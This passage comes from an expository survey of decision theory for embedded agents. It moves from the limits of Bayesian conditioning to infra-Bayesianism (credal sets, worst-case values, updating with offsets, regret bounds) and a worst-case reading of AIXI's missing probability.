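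The larger prior can guide the agent only if it exists before the change, which is sometimes possible. *Bayesian Recalibration* treats learning about one's own reliability as conditioning on statements about it. Suppose the agent starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, that its 90 per cent judgements come true 90 per cent of the time and that they come true 70 per cent of the time. After 70 of 100 such judgements come true, the odds in favour of the lower figure are nearly five million to one, so ordinary conditioning lowers these forecasts to 70 per cent. This needs only a modest addition to the prior, but the agent must have suspected this particular fault beforehand.

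Calculations are harder to include. Testing whether a number is prime looks like conditioning if the agent treats the number as if it were a random one of that size, which is useful for this question. But an agent that plans 300 different yes-or-no calculations faces about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of results, too many to store a probability for each. A compact formula would take less space, but working out what it implies after each result may require another long calculation, and the agent would be uncertain about that outcome too.

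Being part of the world doesn't by itself force an agent to update in ways other than conditioning. The self-predicting agents with reflective oracles only ever condition, though no physical agent has their computing power. Even uncertainty about mathematics doesn't quite force other updates, since Eisenstat's prior can be updated by conditioning on theorems, though it can't learn from patterns among them. And any agent could refuse to change its beliefs except by conditioning on observations, but it would then ignore new ideas and the results of its own thinking. The case for other updates is therefore practical. Nobody knows how an agent of limited size could use all the reasoning it is capable of while only ever conditioning.

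Forgetting is the clearest exception, because conditioning never makes an agent less certain of what it has already learned. If an agent was certain yesterday that it was raining and has since deleted the record, its probability that yesterday was dry has risen from zero, and even the formal construction can't represent that change.

### A hypothesis that the model is wrong

A less demanding defence is to reserve some prior weight for "my model is wrong" and increase that weight when the other hypotheses predict badly. But Bayes' rule can't compute the new weight, because "my model is wrong" doesn't assign the data a definite probability.

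One could give the hypothesis "my model is wrong" a probability for each coin flip by assuming that every flip is fair if the model is wrong. The earlier learner considered coins with a 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of heads when the real coin had two heads. If it also reserves 1 per cent for this hypothesis, then after 100 heads it is surer than ever that its model is right, because 0.6 is closer to the truth than 0.5. The odds on the hypothesis against the 0.6 coin have fallen by a factor of about 80 million.

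If the reserve uses Laplace's rule instead, it gives 100 heads in a row a probability of 1/101 and soon gains most of the posterior probability. But the reserve is then a definite hypothesis, that the data come from a coin of unknown bias. We can use it to detect a coin whose bias is not on the original list, but not other kinds of sequence, such as runs that keep doubling in length.

Demski has suggested a special hypothesis whose probabilities needn't sum to one, so that it could give every outcome a fixed score. For the coin, no fixed score can both detect that it is two-headed and keep the 0.6 hypothesis when it is true. The score must be above 0.6 to displace that hypothesis after a long run of heads, but if the coin really does have a 0.6 chance of heads, any score above about 0.51 will eventually displace it.

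A statistical test avoids this by checking for a specific mismatch, such as too many heads. A failed test can give the learner reason to stop trusting its model even when no better model is available. The learner must then find a new hypothesis, and its existing probabilities don't determine which one to choose.

### Conflicts between earlier and later selves

Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 1/2 and A a probability of 0.6 given E, but will give A a probability of 0.8 after learning E. If it learns E, it will be offered a ticket for 0.7 that pays 1 if A is true. The later self will expect to gain 0.1 by buying the ticket, but the present self expects that purchase to lose 0.1. Since E has a probability of 1/2, the present self would pay up to 0.05 now to have the offer withdrawn. The later self might then pay to get it back.

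People sometimes guard against beliefs they expect to hold later, as when someone hands over her car keys before she starts drinking. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) argues that rationality doesn't require reflection, because a person may rightly foresee that her later beliefs will be unreliable. He also argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out an avoidable change in belief that violates reflection. He treats conditioning and Jeffrey's rule as special cases of this advice. An agent that can't condition can still consider whether it would now endorse the process that will change its beliefs.

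An agent can reasonably adopt an update process even if it expects to lose something by it. Suppose it plans to forget how the weather in the north and south valleys is related. This exposes it to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on rain in the south for 0.8, with the sale called off unless it rains in the north. Once the agent has forgotten the relation and learned that it rained in the north, he buys the ticket back for 0.5. By adding a side bet, he makes 0.15 for certain. The agent may still reasonably forget if there is no such bookmaker around, or if the freed memory is worth more than the likely losses.

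Logical inductors offer some reassurance about updates that come from calculation, because they learn to trust their own later prices. Demski notes that this trust applies to the mathematical process, not to whatever the agent's computer contains tomorrow, which a hardware fault might have altered. An inductor also doesn't have to trust a different inductor that has run for longer, at least about sentences that the axioms can't decide. The agent therefore needs to distinguish continued reasoning from interference with its reasoning, and the theory assumes that it can do this.

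New hypotheses are harder to anticipate. Before the mechanic thought of the starter motor, she couldn't give a probability to "tomorrow I will give the starter motor 0.2", so reflection didn't constrain that change. She could at most expect that something she hadn't considered would turn up, and decide how far to trust the way she comes up with ideas.

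## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A Bayesian can't directly use the claim "my model is wrong", or even a much more modest claim such as "every even-numbered bit will be 0". The second claim gives no sequence a probability until someone adds a rule for the odd-numbered bits, which may follow no rule the agent could compute. The Solomonoff prior doesn't reliably solve this, since joint AIXI's mixture could fail to learn that its observations copied its actions.

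Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, since 2020. It lets an agent use such claims as hypotheses without specifying the rest of the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they argue that an agent that can't learn the true environment can still hope to learn some property of it. They want to guarantee good behaviour whenever the environment has easily computed properties that an agent can exploit, however complicated the rest of it is.

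### Credal sets and the worst case

In this theory a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. For the claim about even-numbered bits, the set contains every distribution under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips under one of these distributions, all 1 under another, and follow incomputable patterns under others. The agent assigns no weights to the distributions in the set. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set with one member. A claim like "this coin lands heads between 50 and 75 per cent of the time" is also a hypothesis in this theory.

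Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates it with two urns from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually pay less for a bet that pays $100 on the second urn than for the same bet on the first, whichever colour they bet on. No prior explains this, because under any single distribution the bets on red and black from one urn must together be worth $100, so they can't both be worth less than $50.

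A credal set does explain it. Suppose the chance of drawing red from the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent values each action by its worst case:

value of an action = lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set

The bet on red is then worth $40, because the chance of red may be only 0.4, and the bet on black is also worth $40, because the chance of red may be 0.6. The agent picks the action, or the whole policy, with the highest worst-case value. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy call the imaginary opponent that picks the worst member of the set "Murphy". Kosoy points out that this opponent only represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities attached. If the world isn't hostile, the agent can expect to do better than the value it calculated.

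Credal sets also contain every weighted average of their members. This doesn't change the agent's choices, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value being averaged.

### A bet against a predictor

A Bayesian and an agent with a credal set can make different choices in the following betting game. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is independently "yes" with probability one half. Omega, who can predict how the bettor would answer each question, chooses which one to ask. The bettor can answer or decline. A right answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

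Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice, and he is sure that nothing he says can affect either. Whichever question he hears, one of the two replies must have at least an even chance of being right, so the bet seems worth at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, and he accepts it.

Suppose Bob would say "yes" to both questions. He would be right about both with probability 1/4. Otherwise, Omega asks him one he would get wrong. His average result is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 a round, and every other pair of answers gives the same average.

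Ingrid agrees with Bob about the questions, but her credal set contains every way Omega's choice might be related to the true answers. In one member, whenever exactly one of the two true answers is "no", Omega asks that question. Under that member, saying "yes" to both questions is worth −0.475. For each of the other three pairs of answers, a similar member makes that pair equally bad. Declining is worth 0 under all of them, so Ingrid declines.

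She could do better with a coin that Omega couldn't predict. If the coin chose her answer, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would make 0.05 a round. Kosoy notes that with a credal set, unlike with a prior, a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed one. Diffractor and Vanessa nevertheless build their theory around agents that don't randomise. An embedded agent may have no source of random numbers that the rest of the world can't read or bias.

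A Bayesian who modelled Omega properly would decline too. Bob goes wrong by using the same distribution for every plan he might adopt. He could add the hypothesis that Omega asks a question he would get wrong whenever such a question exists. Under this hypothesis, his answers still wouldn't change the truth, since Omega's prediction of them affects only which question it asks. If he thinks Omega otherwise chooses at random, he should decline once he gives the new hypothesis a probability above 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5 per cent. If he started at 1 per cent and bet on new questions every round, he would pass that threshold in about 20 rounds on average.

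Bob also has to judge each plan as a whole. Suppose he intends to decline, and Omega therefore picks a question at random. If he takes the question as given, each answer has an even chance and a bet again seems to be worth 0.05. But if he were disposed to bet at this point, Omega would have predicted it and asked a different question.

The game is therefore weaker evidence against Bayesianism than it first appears. The main benefit of the credal set is that Ingrid doesn't need to work out Omega's method. Her set also covers an Omega who plays this trick only on Tuesdays, or who predicts imperfectly, whereas Bob needs hypotheses that describe these habits. But if Omega chooses at random, Ingrid gives up 0.05 a round for as long as she keeps this set.

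### Representing a predictor

No single member of Ingrid's set refers to her plan. Omega depends on the plan only because Ingrid fixes it before the minimum determines which member is used. Diffractor and Vanessa use this to represent predictors more exactly, with what they call the Nirvana trick.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The credal set contains two environments, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. An artificial rule gives the agent an infinite reward if it contradicts the prediction. An agent that takes only the opaque box gets $10 in the first environment and an infinite reward in the second, so its worst case is $10. An agent that takes both boxes gets an infinite reward in the first and $1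 in the second, so its worst case is $1. Because a failed prediction is never the worst case, an agent that chooses the action with the best worst case takes only the opaque box. The method needs changes for more complicated problems, which Diffractor and Vanessa provide.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a small program on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But the researchers had told it exactly how the prediction depended on its policy, so the test involved no imprecise probabilities. A Bayesian who compared policies in the same way would have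 done equally well.

### Remembering what didn't happen

Updating a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately loses information, as *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains. Suppose one member gave the latest observation a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1. After both are rescaled to sum to one, there is no record that the first predicted better. The remedy is to attach a scale λ to each member, which shrinks more the lower the probability that member gave the observation.

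An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows that a scale isn't enough. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads".

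Before the flip, the agent can see that it should say "tails" after tails, which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Its remaining decision is what to say after heads:

| Plan for heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails", and the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what it can still earn, it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails", because either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. A small change to the rewards would make it abandon the plan. If REVERSE HEADS gave a reward of 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads, "tails" would still be the better plan before the toss, but an agent that ignored the tails branch would say "heads" after seeing heads.

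What it has forgotten is that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in COPY and only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, counting the one-half chance of tails. The agent was relatively safe in COPY, so it should use the heads branch to protect itself in REVERSE HEADS. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore gives each member an offset b as well:

value under a member = λ · (expected reward in what remains possible) + b

When an observation rules out some branches, the rule removes them from the distribution and adds to b what they contributed to the member's expected reward. After heads, both environments have a λ of 0.5, while b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. In the worst case, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0.25, as before the flip. The last step shifts and rescales the set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has value 1. Here it subtracts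 0.25 and doubles the result, which doesn't affect the ranking.

If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every action and the rule reduces to conditioning. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this for their program, which made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

The offset makes the agent stick to its original plan, much as conditioning protects against a Dutch book when a Bayesian announces her updates. But it also makes the agent's beliefs depend on its goals. Two infra-Bayesians who start with the same set and see the same evidence can end up with different sets because their rewards differ, whereas Bayesians with the same prior and evidence always have the same posterior. The agent must also know what reward it would have received in situations that never arose, and adamShimi notes that the theory doesn't solve the problem of calculating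 this.

### Guarantees when one of the sets is true

An agent that can't learn the true distribution needs a different standard of success. Kosoy's thesis provides one for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the learner doesn't know. In every round, the outcome comes from some distribution in the chosen arm's set. An adversary may choose a different distribution each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

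The learner's regret over N rounds compares it with someone who knew the sets:

regret = N · (best worst-case reward of any arm) − (learner's expected total reward in the worst case)

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations varies with the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and leaves the split open. The city can't learn to predict the traffic to either destination, but it can learn the expected total and choose the light settings that work best for the least favourable split.

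Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that are still plausible. It finds the one that promises the highest worst-case reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the list. If the promise was true, the learner has earned what it hoped for, and if it was false, the learner has ruled something out. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, Kosoy proves that regret is at most of the order of

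(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome, and R measures the size of the largest hypothesis. S is the sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes. Regret over N rounds grows only with √N, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces it to about a tenth.

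The theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the average outcome, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 10,000". Inequalities are harder to handle. Kosoy reports that hypotheses that set a minimum for an arm's average reward often have poor regret bounds if the learner sees only its reward.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider class of problems. Its models assign a credal set to each action, and a model is true if the actual distribution of outcomes always lies in the set for the action taken. Several models can be true at once. If one true model guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.7, a learner with low regret on both must earn an average of about 0.7 or more.

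For the kind of bandit in Kosoy's thesis, they reduce the factor of Z² to Z. They also bound regret for problems that unfold over episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A actions. Over T episodes, regret grows no faster than H · √(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

One of their algorithms makes predictions by running a market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts lie outside its credal set. No bettor can win more than the market holds, so the forecasts must move towards the set of any true model. The error in each round is half the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the forecast probabilities and those of the nearest distribution in the true model's set. With 1,000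 models and 99 per cent confidence, the total error is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12, however many rounds there are. This is close to what a Bayesian achieves when the truth is in the prior.

A forecast can be inside the right set and still be inaccurate. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor can't profit from it, but it overstates the agent's reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who makes money whenever the market forecasts more reward than the agent receives.

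In both works, each round or episode starts afresh regardless of what the agent did before. The bounds therefore don't cover irreversible mistakes, which also limited the guarantees for Thompson sampling.

### AIXI's missing probability

Imprecise probabilities can also arise without anyone choosing to use them. One source is the probability missing from a Solomonoff mixture because some of its programs stop producing output. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines how AIXI should interpret this missing probability.

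Suppose the mixture assigns probability 0.6 to the next symbol being 1 and 0.1 to it being 0. A common interpretation is that the missing 0.3 is the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and they think it just as natural to interpret the 0.3 as total ignorance. The agent then has a credal set in which the probability of a 1 ranges from 0.6 to 0.9.

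Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if the next symbol is 1. Both readings give this a value of 0.6 if death counts as zero. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual way of adding up rewards agrees with the ignorance reading in general. The readings differ when rewards can be negative. If a 1 brings a penalty of 1 and a 0 brings nothing, the value is −0.6 on the death reading and −0.9 on the ignorance reading, which takes the worst case. Earlier researchers had noticed that, on the death reading, an agent with only negative rewards has a reason to seek death. On the ignorance reading it doesn't, because it assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses don't predict. Wyeth and Hutter also find that the ignorance reading can make values somewhat easier to compute.

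These credal sets are much less expressive than those of infra-Bayesianism. A program that can't predict the first bit stops there and gives no probability to anything that follows, so it can't skip the odd-numbered bits and still predict that the even-numbered ones will be 0.

### Credal sets over physical worlds

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) applies credal sets to an agent that has to find itself in a physical universe. Its hypotheses concern both the state of the universe and the results of computations, including the agent's own. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, a calculator is running a multiplication if a different product would require a different display, while a stone that would look the same whatever the product isn't running it. The agent finds itself in the same way, wherever the physical state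 depends on its own program's output, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate bridge hypothesis. Rewards depend on which computations run and what they output. In the theory's original form, the agent can't prefer that a computation not run, which would seem to prevent it from wanting to stop a computation that amounts to someone's suffering.

### The cost of caution

Many people first object that worst-case reasoning is too timid. Aryal and colleagues measured this with two arms, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Risky worlds differed from safe ones only in that the 0.7 arm occasionally made the agent lose 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was which, but none to whether the world was risky.

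When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian with the correct prior. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610. But when 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, equivalent to taking the worse arm 99 times, while the Bayesian with the correct prior had a regret of only 0.4.

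The large gap in risky worlds depends on an extreme prior. Taking a trapped arm loses 9.6 on average and needlessly avoiding a safe one loses 0.4, so a Bayesian who gave risky worlds a probability above 4 per cent would also have avoided the arm. The experiment is better evidence about how large the loss from each mistake can be than about which theory to prefer.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the agent's caution depends on how broad its credal sets are. No amount of data resolves uncertainty *within* a set about a matter the set leaves open, but an agent can learn which of several sets is true. If "the better arm is safe" were a separate hypothesis, a learner with low regret would have to test it, and in safe worlds it would soon earn the higher reward. In risky worlds, the same test could lose the agent 1,000. Only pulling the arm reveals whether it is trapped, so the designer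 has to decide in advance which risk the agent should take.

### What still has to be true

Regret bounds apply only if at least one of the agent's models is true, so they still require a form of realizability. Appel and Kosoy claim only that this assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic".

A hypothesis can be much weaker than a full description of the world and still guarantee good predictions. In the sequence of doubling runs, which no coin of fixed bias could predict well, the side changes at most 20 times in the first million flips. Someone who always guesses that the last side will come up again is therefore wrong at most 21 times in those flips, counting the first. The same bound holds for any other sequence with so few changes, even one that no program could generate. Checking the hypothesis requires only counting the changes, so irreflexivity doesn't rule it out, as it would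 a full simulation of the source.

Credal sets can be true in worlds that react against the agent. The mapmaker can't draw the road correctly, but "the road will go east or west of the hill" is true whatever map she publishes. However, she can't use it to decide which way to drive. A set that contains every possible distribution is always true, but it guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the worst possible outcome. For the theory to be useful, the agent needs partial descriptions that are both true and informative.

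A true description can also be fragile. One stray 1 in an even-numbered position refutes "every even-numbered bit is 0". The designer can allow for this by giving each even-numbered bit a chance of up to 0.001 of being a 1, but each allowance adds distributions to the set and can lower the reward the set guarantees. Nobody has shown in general how a designer who doesn't know the world should choose the allowances.

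### Computation

A partial hypothesis may take little computation to check, but the agent still has to search through many such hypotheses and solve a worst-case problem for each decision. Appel and Kosoy improve on earlier regret bounds but don't address computational efficiency. They leave open whether any algorithm for their episodic problems can achieve regret that grows with √T while its running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

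Aryal and colleagues save some work by storing only the corners of each credal set, as one might store a polygon by its vertices. This works because the worst case always occurs at a corner, and updating never creates new corners. Their program handles a single decision that the agent faces repeatedly, with a small number of hypotheses and possible outcomes. It does not yet handle decisions that unfold over several steps, continuous states or large classes of hypotheses.
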